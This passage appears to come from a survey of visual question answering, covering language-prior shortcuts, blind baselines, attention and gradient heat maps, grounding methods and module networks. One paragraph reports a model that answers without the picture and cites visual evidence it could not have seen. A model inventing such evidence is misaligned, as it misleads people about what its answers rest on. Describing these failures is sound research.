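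Some questions never got a second picture with a different answer. For 22% of questions, workers found no suitable picture, sometimes because the object was too small for the similar photographs to contain it, and sometimes because few photographs show the alternative, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In another 9% or so, the new answer was the same as the old one. A blind model, which sees only the question, can therefore still do fairly well. About 195,000 of the 443,000 training entries are added partners, which pair an existing question with a second picture. A blind model that got every original entry right and every partner wrong would score about 56%.

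Goyal and colleagues first trained models on the old data and tested them on the paired data. Accuracy fell from 48.21% to 41.40% for the blind model, from 54.40% to 47.56% for the joint embedding model, and from 60.36% to 54.22% for the challenge winner. The models that used images lost about as much as the blind one, between six and seven points, which suggests that the lost accuracy had come from the language prior.

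After training on the full paired data, the winner recovered to 59.14%, while the blind model reached only 43.01%. Seeing the image now improved accuracy by 16 points instead of 12. Some of the recovery may come from the larger training set, since the winner reached 56.08% when trained on a version half the size.

Pairs also allow a stricter score, which counts a question only if the model gets both pictures right. The attention model from the 2016 behaviour study managed this for 13.5% of pairs after training on the old data and 17.7% after training on the paired data. In nearly half the pairs (49.4%) it still gave the same answer to both pictures. Its ordinary accuracy was 54.57%, which gives a much more flattering impression. (The same paper also uses the pairs to train a model that shows a counter-example picture along with its answer.)

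### Changing the answers between training and test

Even with pairs, answers follow roughly the same frequencies in the test set as in the training set, so learning the frequencies still helps a model. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the frequencies differ in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same right answer, such as every "What color is the" question whose answer is "white", and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. They assigned the groups so that the training set still covered almost all the words in the test questions and about 95% of the test answers.

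They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". In its first version, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training and "skiing" is the most common in testing. A model that recognises skiing can still answer correctly, but a model that has learned to answer "tennis" can't. Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested a set of models on the original data, on the paired data and on the VQA-CP version of the paired data:

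| Model | Original data | Paired data | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 35.13% | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question only (blind) | 48.23% | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Joint embedding, 2015 | 54.40% | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| Compositional model | 54.83% | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| Stacked attention model | 55.86% | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| Challenge winner, 2016 | 60.97% | 59.71% | 36.33% |

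Every model scored at least 23 points lower on VQA-CP than on the paired data. The joint embedding model was less than four points ahead of the blind one on VQA-CP. The compositional model, which had been slightly behind stacked attention on the paired data, moved ahead of it.

They also built a model that made it harder to answer from the prior alone. One part uses the question, without its opening words, to find the relevant region of the picture and recognise what is there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another part uses the question to predict what kind of answer is needed, such as a colour, and the model returns the recognised word of that kind. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP, against 24.96% for the stacked attention model it was based on. On the ordinary paired data it scored lower, at 48.24% against 52.02%, because it could no longer exploit the prior.

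One objection to VQA-CP is that it penalises models for learning something true of their training data. Nobody would expect a person who had seen only white plates to be unbiased about the colour of the next one. The researchers partly accepted this objection, and hoped that future models would fall back on priors about the world, such as that the sky is usually blue, when their confidence in the visual evidence was low.

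Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed a worse problem with VQA-CP in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Each group of questions goes only into training or only into testing, so answers that are common in one are rare in the other. Models can therefore use a new shortcut, avoiding answers that were common in training. The researchers wrote a program that ignores the picture, looks up the question's opening words, and picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It got 83.25% of yes/no questions and 49.30% of number questions right, more than any published method, but only 0.02% of all other questions.

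In another experiment, Teney and colleagues made an ordinary trained model always give its second choice. Its yes/no accuracy rose from 42.98% to 82.44% on VQA-CP but fell from 79.45% to 44.12% on a sample held out from the training data, which had the usual answer frequencies. VQA-CP had no separate validation set, so most researchers had tuned their methods on the test set and could have unintentionally produced something like this inversion. Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and concentrating on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers.

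A sharp drop on VQA-CP is therefore good evidence that a model relied on answer frequencies, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it used the image.

### Blind tests of current models

Benchmarks for vision-language models now often offer multiple-choice options, which can reveal the answer as much as the question does. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49% to 60% on 960 questions without the pictures and 57% to 94% with them. In *MMGist* (2026), Yuan, Ruan and colleagues gave five models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the pictures. The models got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of all the questions because they could be answered from the text.

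They distinguish two ways a model can answer correctly without using the image. The wording or the options may leave only one sensible answer, or the question may ask for a fact that a large model already knows. Only the first is a defect in the model's reasons. A student who answers a biology question from memory, without consulting the diagram, hasn't cheated, but an examiner can't use that answer to judge whether the student can read diagrams.

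A blind score can also be high by chance. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models with and without pictures on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had removed the questions that blind models could answer. On 303 of its 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models did no better with the picture than without. But when the researchers shuffled the blind results across questions to remove any real connection, they still got 17.0%. Only the difference of 3.2 points needs an explanation other than chance, and it was largest in mathematics and science. Every model was wrong both with and without the picture on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without it on just 26.

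Models also still give constant answers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that many of the scores that held up without the image came from models that kept giving one answer, which happened to match a frequent label. Some dataset builders now check for such problems before publishing. For the Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues regularly ran models on the questions alone and rewrote or dropped those the models could answer.

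Withholding every picture from a question that comes with several does not show whether one of them would be enough to answer it. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) audited 32,688 such questions from 19 public benchmarks. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each question first from the text and then with the pictures, and noted whether a single picture was enough. A person settled disagreements. Together with an automatic filter, the audit found that 24.2% of the questions can be answered from one picture (21.2%) or from the question alone (3.0%). In MaRVL, where the task is to check a statement against a pair of photographs, the combined share is 55.8%.

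Two reviewers checked a sample of 1,000 questions and agreed with the audit's verdicts 82.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (82.3%). The audit's percentages are estimates, since reasonable people would classify some questions differently.

To see whether models actually exploit this, Cho and colleagues turned all the pictures grey except one and computed

$$\rho = \frac{\text{accuracy with one picture} - \text{accuracy with text only}}{\text{accuracy with all pictures} - \text{accuracy with text only}}$$

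The ratio is the share of the accuracy gain from all the pictures that a model gets with only one. For a model that scores 40% from the text alone and 60% with all the pictures, a ratio of 0.78 means a score of about 56% with one picture. Across 23 open models, the median ratio was 0.78 on the questions that the audit removed and 0.18 on those it kept.

When three models answered incorrectly on questions that need several pictures, the wrong answer matched one of the model's own single-picture answers 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 46% to 53% for a wrong option picked at random. So the models often answered from one picture even when the question needed more. Cho and colleagues point out that training which rewards only the final answer gives this shortcut full credit whenever the answer is correct.

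Questions can also be made hard to guess. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but does not show, such as whether a van would fit between two parked cars. The answers are free text, and a grader accepts one only if it contains every required point. People scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% without the pictures and videos.

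That gap is far wider than any blind baseline showed in 2015, and is good evidence that most of this model's correct answers here depended on the image. The blind score probably understates what guessing could achieve, because the instructions for the blind run told the model to say when it lacked information rather than guess. But few of the blind successes were repeatable. Over three attempts, the model got 67 of the 522 questions right at least once and only four right every time.

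The model gave reasons for some of those lucky answers. One question asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director without getting up. The model, which had no picture, answered no and gave the reason that the director was too far away. The answer was right, and the grader accepted it. Another question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the conclusion. The model correctly answered that it was a flash flood or debris flow, and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs, which it could not have seen.

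## Attention maps: where the model looked, and what that explains

Withholding the picture shows whether a model needs it, but not which part the model used. Attention models seem to supply that information with no extra work, because they already give each region of the picture a weight when they compute an answer. Drawing these weights over the photograph produces a heat map that is brighter where the weight is larger. These attention maps became a popular way to explain a VQA answer.

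### How attention weights the regions

The joint embedding model of 2015 represents the whole photograph as one vector. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) instead uses a separate vector for each region. It takes VGGNet's output from a slightly earlier layer, a grid of 14 × 14 vectors, one for each square of 32 × 32 pixels. A further layer converts these 196 vectors to the same length as the question vector. Here $v_i$ is the vector of region *i* and *q* is the question vector.

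The model first gives each region a score that depends on the question. Softmax, which also produces the answer probabilities, turns these scores into weights:

$$s_i = w \cdot \tanh(W_v v_i + W_q\, q + b), \qquad p = \text{softmax}(s)$$

It then averages the region vectors with those weights and adds the question:

$$\tilde v = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad u = \tilde v + q$$

A final layer predicts the answer from *u*. Training fits $W_v$, $W_q$, *w* and *b* with the usual loss on the answers, without labels showing which regions are relevant.

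The network is "stacked" because it repeats the procedure, with *u* in place of *q* and new tables of weights. For example, given the question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the first round spreads its weight over the bicycle, the basket and the dogs inside it, and the second concentrates on the dogs. The two-round model scored 58.7% on the 2015 benchmark, about a point more than the joint embedding model. It did better on questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number (46.1% against 43.1%) and slightly worse on yes/no questions. A third round did not help.

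Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, put weights on the question's words too. Someone who wants a count of the horses in a picture can ask how many there are or how many the model can see, and a model that relies on the first three words, "how many horses", should treat both questions alike. In one version of their model, a table *C* has a row for each word and a column for each region, and each entry measures how well that word and that region match:

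$$C = \tanh(Q^\top W_b V), \qquad a^v = \text{softmax}\big(w^\top \tanh(W_v V + (W_q Q)\,C)\big)$$

Here *Q* holds the word vectors, *V* holds the region vectors, and $a^v$ is the list of weights on the regions. The same formula with the roles swapped gives the weights on the words. An alternating version summarises the question, uses the summary to weight the regions, and then uses the result to weight the words.

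Both versions do this at three levels, for single words, for phrases of up to three words and for the whole question. Each answer therefore comes with three heat maps of the picture and three of the question, which can disagree. The maps also differ in importance. Lu and colleagues retrained the alternating version with equal weights in place of the learned ones at one level at a time. Accuracy on the validation set fell by 1.7 points from 57.0% when they did this at the question level, but by only 0.2 points at the word level, so the word-level map shows attention that contributes little to the model's accuracy.

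### Opposite maps, same answer

A heat map seems to say which regions the answer came from. A small example shows that it may not. Suppose a picture has three regions with the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so that region 3 is exactly the average of regions 1 and 2. Compare the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) with the weights (0, 0, 1):

$$0.5\,(2,0) + 0.5\,(0,2) + 0\,(1,1) = (1,1), \qquad 0\,(2,0) + 0\,(0,2) + 1\,(1,1) = (1,1)$$

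Everything after this step depends only on the average and the question, so the model returns the same answer with the same probability. But the first heat map is bright on regions 1 and 2 and dark on region 3, and the second is the reverse. (Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but it can come as close as one likes.)

Two different attention maps are unlikely to give exactly the same average in a real model, because each region vector has hundreds of numbers and is seldom an exact mixture of the others. Different maps that give nearly the same average should be common. Two patches of the same sky have almost the same vector, so moving weight from one to the other changes the map but hardly changes the average.

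Even when only one set of weights would work, the map leaves out much of how the model reaches its answer. Each region's vector depends on a wider area than its own 32 × 32 pixels, since VGGNet has already mixed neighbouring areas by that layer. The weights show how much of each vector goes into the average, but not what the last layer does with that average. And because the model adds *q* after the weighting, the question can influence the answer without passing through the map. For example, a model may put all its weight on the racket and still answer "tennis" only because the question began with "What sport is".

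Yang and colleagues checked 100 of their model's wrong answers on another dataset, COCO-QA, and the results suggest that a good attention map is a weak sign of a good answer. In 36 cases the question was ambiguous or the label was faulty. In the other 64, the model attended to the wrong region 22 times and the right region 42 times, so about two thirds of the genuine mistakes came with a sensible-looking map.

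### Importance maps

Another kind of heat map comes from experiments on a trained model, even one without attention. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal and colleagues made these importance maps for a joint embedding model in two ways.

Occlusion is the simpler method. The researchers divided the photograph into 16 × 16 cells, covered one cell at a time with a grey patch, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. If "parrot" has a probability of 0.80 and covering the cell that contains the bird's head lowers it to 0.35, that cell's importance is 0.45. They did the same with the question, deleting one word at a time.

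The other method, guided backpropagation, uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the answer's probability changes when one input number changes slightly, and the procedure that trains a network can calculate it for every pixel in one pass from the answer back to the picture. VGGNet contains many steps that keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Write $h$ for the number entering such a step and $G$ for the gradient coming back from the answer. The ordinary gradient that passes further back is $G$ if $h > 0$ and zero otherwise, while the guided version also requires $G > 0$:

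$$G_{\text{ordinary}} = [h>0]\cdot G, \qquad G_{\text{guided}} = [h>0]\cdot[G>0]\cdot G$$

If the inputs are 3, −1 and 2 and the returning gradients are 0.4, 0.7 and −0.5, the ordinary rule passes back 0.4, 0 and −0.5, and the guided rule passes back 0.4, 0 and 0. Discarding the negative gradients makes the pictures sharper, but the result is no longer the true rate of change of anything in the model.

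Grad-CAM, the third common method, works on the network's last grid of region vectors instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, describe that layer as the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. For each position *k* in the vectors, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the answer's score *y* over all *Z* regions, and then uses these averages to add up each region's numbers:

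$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ik}}, \qquad M_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_{ik}\Big)$$

$A_{ik}$ is the *k*-th number in region *i*'s vector, and $M_i$ is the region's brightness on the map. Suppose two regions have the vectors (3, 1) and (0, 2), and the average gradients are 0.5 and −0.5. Region 1 gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Region 2 gets −1, which the formula turns into 0.

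All three methods measure influence on the answer, which is closer to what people want from an explanation than a weight from the middle of the calculation, but they can also mislead. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one leaves the other visible, so occlusion scores both as unimportant. A grey square is also unlike anything in the training photographs, so the square itself may cause part of the effect. Gradients only describe the effect of tiny changes, and when a model is almost certain of its answer, a tiny change to even the decisive region may have almost no effect.

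Still, Goyal and colleagues found that the occlusion results could predict with 72% accuracy whether the model was right, based on the number of cells and words whose removal changed the answer.

### Comparing the maps with people's

If models use the same evidence as people, their attention maps should resemble maps of what people need to see. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected such human maps on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a question and a blurred photograph, and rubbed parts of the photograph with the mouse to sharpen them gradually.

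Das and colleagues tried three versions of the sharpening task. In the first, workers didn't know the answer and sometimes stopped too early. For example, a worker counting the visible players might sharpen two, answer "2", and miss a third elsewhere. In the second, workers saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting somebody else answer. In the third, they also saw the sharp original. New workers then answered questions using the partly sharpened pictures, and got 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% right for the three versions, in that order. People got 80.0% right with fully sharp pictures, so the second version had kept nearly everything they needed to answer. The researchers used it to collect maps for about 60,000 question-picture pairs.

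They then shrank each map to 14 × 14 cells, ranked the cells by brightness, and computed the rank correlation between a model's map and a person's. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Goyal and colleagues used the same 1,374 validation pairs for their importance maps. The last column of the table covers only the pairs in which people sharpened areas away from the centre.

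| Map compared with people's maps | Measured by | All pairs | Away from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | Das and colleagues | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, word level | Das and colleagues | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrase level | Das and colleagues | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, question level | Das and colleagues | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency, ignoring the question | Das and colleagues | 0.497 | −0.063 |
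| Occlusion, model without attention | Goyal and colleagues | 0.173 | not measured |
| Guided backpropagation, same model | Goyal and colleagues | 0.292 | not measured |
| Another person | Das and colleagues | 0.623 | not measured |

The saliency maps come from an older program that predicts where people's eyes go when they look freely at a picture for three seconds. It never receives the question, yet its maps were much closer to people's maps than any attention model's were.

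Much of this comes from a bias towards the centre of the picture. Photographers put interesting things in the middle, and the workers who wrote the questions asked about them. A map that is bright in the middle of every picture correlates at 0.458 with people's maps, which is also higher than for any attention model, and at 0.877 with the saliency maps. Das and colleagues therefore removed every human map that correlated positively with the central one. On the remaining maps, the best attention model did better than saliency, at 0.114 against −0.063.

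The reversal shows that the attention model's weights respond to the question, as they should, but it is weak evidence of anything more. Removing the central cases guarantees that a map that favours the centre will do badly on the rest, and 0.114 is close to no relation.

More surprisingly, guided backpropagation on a plain joint embedding model, which has no attention step, gave maps slightly closer to people's than any of the attention maps (0.292 against 0.264). A model evidently doesn't need an attention step for its answers to depend on the parts of the picture that people find relevant, and having one didn't bring the maps much closer to people's.

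Correlation with a person's map measures plausibility, so an unfaithful map can still score well. One example is a map centred on the skis, for the model that answers "skiing" because of the snow. Das and colleagues also point out that people's maps aren't the only adequate ones. To identify a cat in a picture, any region that contains the whole cat is enough, however large, and a person can often manage with less.

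### Does attention explain an answer?

The dispute became sharpest in research on text, where models put weights on words instead of regions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that classify and answer questions about text. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting a word. Shuffling the weights frequently left the output almost unchanged. For many inputs, they could also construct a very different set of weights that gave nearly the same output, much as in the example with three regions. They concluded that a heat map of the weights should not count as the reason for an answer, because an equally good heat map could highlight different words.

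Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection was that the model computes the weights from the same vectors it then averages, so substituting weights by hand, separately for each input, may produce combinations of weights and vectors that no trained model would. In the three-region example, if a region's score were just a weighted sum of its numbers, region 3's score would always lie exactly midway between the scores of regions 1 and 2, and the model could produce neither of the two heat maps. The tanh in the scoring formula makes both possible, but a trained model would still have to learn them.

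To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original model's outputs while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They then gave each model's weights to a simpler network as a guide to which words matter. The original weights were more useful than the deliberately different ones, so they had captured something about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They conceded that on some of the datasets equal weights worked as well as learned ones, so the weights there can't explain much.

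The two sides partly mean different things by "explain". Jain and Wallace want the weights to identify what produced the output, and no other weights to be able to produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept a weaker standard, under which the weights can be one reasonable account among several. Someone who wants to know whether a VQA model used the racket needs the stricter standard, and showing that the weights carry useful information doesn't meet it.

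Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether attention weights in a VQA model identify the objects that affect its answer. They used UpDn, which puts its weights on objects found by a detector instead of squares in a grid. They hid one object at a time and ranked the objects by how much the score of the model's answer changed. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with a gradient-based measure. Some agreement between gradients and occlusion is to be expected, since both measure how the output responds to a change in the input. The 0.10 correlation still counts against attention maps as explanations, because the objects with the largest weights were hardly more likely than others to be the ones whose removal most affected the score.

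Later models produce many attention maps for each answer, so researchers have to choose which to show. The VQA model in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) has four attention layers with twelve heads each, which makes 48 sets of weights per answer. Ray and colleagues write that researchers commonly choose which layers and heads to display by looking at the results. This favours maps that look sensible to people, whether or not they affect the model's answer.

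### Training models to look where people look

Some researchers tried to fix the models rather than the maps. If human attention maps show the right evidence, a model could learn to use that evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues tested two ways of teaching UpDn to do this, using human maps for about 6% of the training data.

Attention weights can be trained directly to rank objects as people do. On VQA-CP, a benchmark whose common answers change between training and test, this did not improve accuracy, which was 39.37% with the added training and 39.49% without it. The researchers attribute this to the later layers, which receive the attended regions but can ignore a well-chosen one if the question alone suggests an answer.

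Their own method, human importance-aware network tuning (HINT), puts the pressure on the gradients. For each object *r*, it adds up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the object's vector to get an importance $\alpha_r$. It then finds the set *S* of all pairs of objects that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, and adds a penalty for each:

$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{answer}}$$

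If people found the boy more relevant than the bench, but the model's importances are 0.2 for the boy and 0.5 for the bench, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. The last term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets its relative strength. Gradients depend on all the layers up to the answer, so the ranking penalty affects the later layers too.

HINT raised accuracy to 46.73% on VQA-CP and from 62.85% to 63.38% on the ordinary paired data. The correlation between the model's importance scores and people's attention maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model was now "right for the right reasons".

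*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested that conclusion by training HINT with the human maps, with the same maps inverted so that irrelevant objects counted as important, and with random numbers. Without HINT, the model scored 40.1% on VQA-CP. It scored 48.2% with human maps, 48.0% with inverted maps and 48.1% with random numbers. A similar method, self-critical reasoning, gained about nine points in all three conditions. For both methods, the differences between human maps and the inverted or random ones were not statistically significant.

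The content of the maps did not produce the gain. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra penalty interferes with what the model had learned about common answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with human maps, and nearly all of the improvement on the test came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing, so a model only has to lose its preference for "no" to do better. When they trained the same way on the ordinary paired data, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

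To confirm this, they replaced the maps with a crude penalty that contains no information about the pictures. It pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, whether or not the model is right. With the penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9%, more than HINT reached with human maps.

Training on human maps had some effect on which evidence the models used. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the object with the most influence on it was among the three that people found most relevant. The models trained on human maps did best by this measure, but only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers met it. So HINT changed accuracy much more than it changed the evidence, and the two changes had different causes.

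Methods that teach a model to use relevant regions may still be useful. Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that both the training and the tests assume, often wrongly, that the image features contain the relevant information. If the detector's vector for a banana doesn't record that it is green, a model can't correctly answer a question about its color by relying on that vector. In their experiments, these methods were much more effective once the evaluation corrected for this. Their criticism gives a reason why the earlier gains from good maps were so small, but it doesn't restore the original claim about HINT, because random maps did equally well under the same conditions.

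### Do maps help people predict a model?

A map might be useful to someone even if it is a poor record of the model's calculation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who tested whether people could name the model's exact answer, also gave workers a task where they only had to say whether the model would be right. Always saying "right" would have scored 58.29%, and workers without practice scored 62.66%. Workers who did 50 practice examples, and saw after each one whether the model had been right, scored 13 points higher than those without practice. That was less than half the gain from feedback in the first task.

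The model was Lu and colleagues' co-attention network. Workers saw its attention maps, Grad-CAM maps, or bars showing its confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. As in the first task, none helped significantly, whether they appeared during practice, the test, or both.

This is what one would expect for the bars, because a small network that Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained to predict the model's failures from those five numbers was right 61.43% of the time, barely more than always predicting that the model would be right. A network given the probabilities of all 1,000 answers got 81%. A network given the question and the Grad-CAM map got 73.14%, against 65% with the question and ordinary image features. So the Grad-CAM maps contained information about failures that a program could learn to extract but people didn't. One worker wrote that "looking at the right spot doesn't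 always mean she will guess correctly".

Ray and colleagues found why people have trouble predicting a model's success from its attention maps. Workers in their study tended to expect a right answer when the map covered the relevant part of the picture, but the maps matched people's maps about equally well whether the model was right or wrong, with average rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.31. For example, when asked what kind of truck a picture showed, the model put its attention weight on the truck but answered "pickup" for a dump truck. Workers who saw the maps correctly predicted whether the model would succeed 56.87% of the time, compared with 57.18% for workers who saw none.

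Making the maps more human-like doesn't solve this. Ray and colleagues trained a network to imitate people's maps, and the resulting maps matched people's much better. But they matched almost as well when the model's answer was wrong (a correlation of 0.54) as when it was right (0.57).

They therefore added a second heat map, called an error map. A separate network learns to predict whether the model will fail, using the picture, the question and the model's internal values, and Grad-CAM then marks the regions behind that prediction. With attention and error maps together, workers' accuracy rose to about 60%. The paper's summary gives the improvement as 30%, but accuracy rose by about three percentage points. In one version, workers became much better at spotting failures (49.31% to 60.42%) and worse at recognising successes (64.02% to 59.53%), so some of the gain came from workers doubting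 the model more in general.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reported a more favourable result. Ninety people completed 10,513 trials in which they predicted whether a model would be right. One group of 15 saw no explanations, and five groups saw attention maps, labelled objects, sentences describing the important regions, or combinations of these. People with explanations predicted better, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions that the model got wrong. The statistical test treated every trial as independent, although each person contributed dozens or hundreds, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

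The participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. Those who gave high ratings predicted better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they followed the rule Ray and colleagues described. One group, which could redraw the attention map and watch the model answer again, became more confident than the others but was less accurate on average.

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to judge the model's general abilities instead of its individual answers. After every four questions, participants ranked how well the model handled actions, attributes, objects and counting. For an older model, the final correlation between these rankings and the true order was 0.757 without attention maps and 0.805 with them (p = 0.07). For a newer model, it was 0.611 without them and 0.921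 with them, a significant difference. However, each group had only ten people, and the newer model's comparison group did unusually badly, which accounts for part of the gap.

Explanations had more to add in some of these studies than in others. Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked one question about 100 pictures, so workers with feedback quickly learned the model's habits for that question and had little left to learn from a map. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues used thousands of different questions, excluding yes/no and counting ones. The model's habits are harder to learn from such questions, so any clue is more useful. Ranking four broad abilities is an easier task, since people see many examples and can average out the misleading maps.

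The explanations also differed. Several in the 2020 study with 90 people relied on object labels and descriptions written by human annotators, and the error maps came from a network trained to detect failure. When such an explanation helps, it may be because it adds information, not because it shows where the model attended.

Ray and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial maps. They score a set of maps by how clearly its match with human attention maps differs between right and wrong answers, since workers seem to use this difference. Ordinary attention maps scored 0.4. A blob in the centre of every picture, unrelated to the model, scored 2.35. They then drew the central blob whenever their failure-predicting network predicted a right answer, and random noise whenever it predicted a wrong one. These maps scored 14.51, higher than any of the real ones.

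## Modules and programs: reasoning steps that can be read

An attention map shows one intermediate step of a long calculation. Some researchers instead built models that do the whole calculation in named steps. Answering "What color is the dog?" takes two steps, finding the dog and naming the color there. "Where is the dog?" shares the finding step, and "What color is the cat?" shares the naming step. A compositional model exploits this overlap by turning each question into a program, an explicit sequence of operations, and running the operations in order. If each operation is its own small neural network, the assembled model is a module network.

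People who call such models interpretable usually claim both that the plan is readable and that each step does what its name says. The plan is readable because anyone can see from the program that the model will look for circles and then look above them. But the step labelled "circle" may not pick out circles. If it highlights a patch of background and a later step finds the answer without using that result, the plan is still readable, but it is a false account of how the model reached its answer.

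### "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. Most of its modules pass each other heat maps of the image, which are much like attention maps except that the weights need not add up to 1.

| Module | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | heat map | attend[red] marks red things |
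| re-attend | heat map | heat map | re-attend[above] moves the bright area upwards |
| combine | two heat maps | heat map | combine[and] keeps what is bright in both |
| classify | image and heat map | answer | classify[color] names the color of the marked region |
| measure | heat map | answer | measure[is] gives "yes" if anything is marked |

To see how they work together, take a picture with three cells in a column, a red triangle in the top cell and a blue circle in the middle one. (The numbers below are invented, and the real combine module learns its own rule.)

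1. Parse. The Stanford Parser, a ready-made grammar program, works out how the words of the question depend on each other. Hand-written rules then drop words like "a" and "the" and reduce the rest to a short formula. "What color is the truck?", for instance, becomes color(truck).
2. Assemble. More rules turn the formula into a network. A term with nothing inside it becomes an attend module, a term with one thing inside it becomes a re-attend module, and a term with two becomes a combine module. The outermost term becomes a measure module for yes/no questions and a classify module for all others. The result here is measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle]))).
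3. Attend. From top to bottom, attend[red] gives the cells 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and attend[circle] gives them 0, 0.9 and 0.1.
4. Shift. re-attend[above] moves the circle's heat map up one cell, to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.
5. Combine. combine[and] keeps the smaller of the two values in each cell, which leaves 0.9, 0.1 and 0.
6. Measure. One cell is bright, so measure[is] answers "yes".

If the triangle and the circle swap places, the red map is 0, 0.9 and 0.1 and the shifted circle map is 0.1, 0 and 0. The smaller of the two values at each position is zero, so the answer is "no".

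Andreas and colleagues tested the design on SHAPES, a set of 15,616 yes/no examples about small grids of colored shapes. It answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a joint embedding model and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When they left the longest questions, which need six modules, out of the training data, the model still answered 89.7% of them correctly. It could therefore combine its modules in arrangements that were not in the training data, which it could not have done by memorizing whole questions.

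Nobody programmed attend[circle] to find circles. Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience", and they trained the modules using only the final answers. They expected each module to specialise because many questions use it. If attend[circle] marked squares, it would lead to wrong answers to every question about circles. This is a reason to expect modules to match their labels, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, and Andreas and colleagues offered as evidence only a few example pictures in which the heat maps looked right.

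### Answers that bypassed the modules

Photographs were harder, partly because the questions about them were more difficult. When Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand, the parser was right 80% to 90% of the time on questions about simple properties of objects, but it did worse on complicated questions. For example, it reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely). Wu and colleagues called this parsing stage the bottleneck of the method.

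Simplifying the question also throws away clues to the answer. "What is flying?" and "what are flying?" both become what(fly), although one answer should be "kite" and the other "kites". And when the picture is poor, it's sensible to guess that a bear is brown, which a module that names the color of a region has no way to do. Andreas and colleagues therefore added an ordinary LSTM that receives only the question, and averaged its answer probabilities with those of the modules. They used a geometric average, which with equal weights is

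$$p(a) \propto \sqrt{p_{\text{modules}}(a)\; p_{\text{question}}(a)}$$

Suppose the modules give "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" 0.3, while the question encoder gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The average favours "yes", at about 0.66. Someone who inspects the heat maps would see the steps lead to "no" and the model answer "yes". (The real model adjusts the weights for each question and image.)

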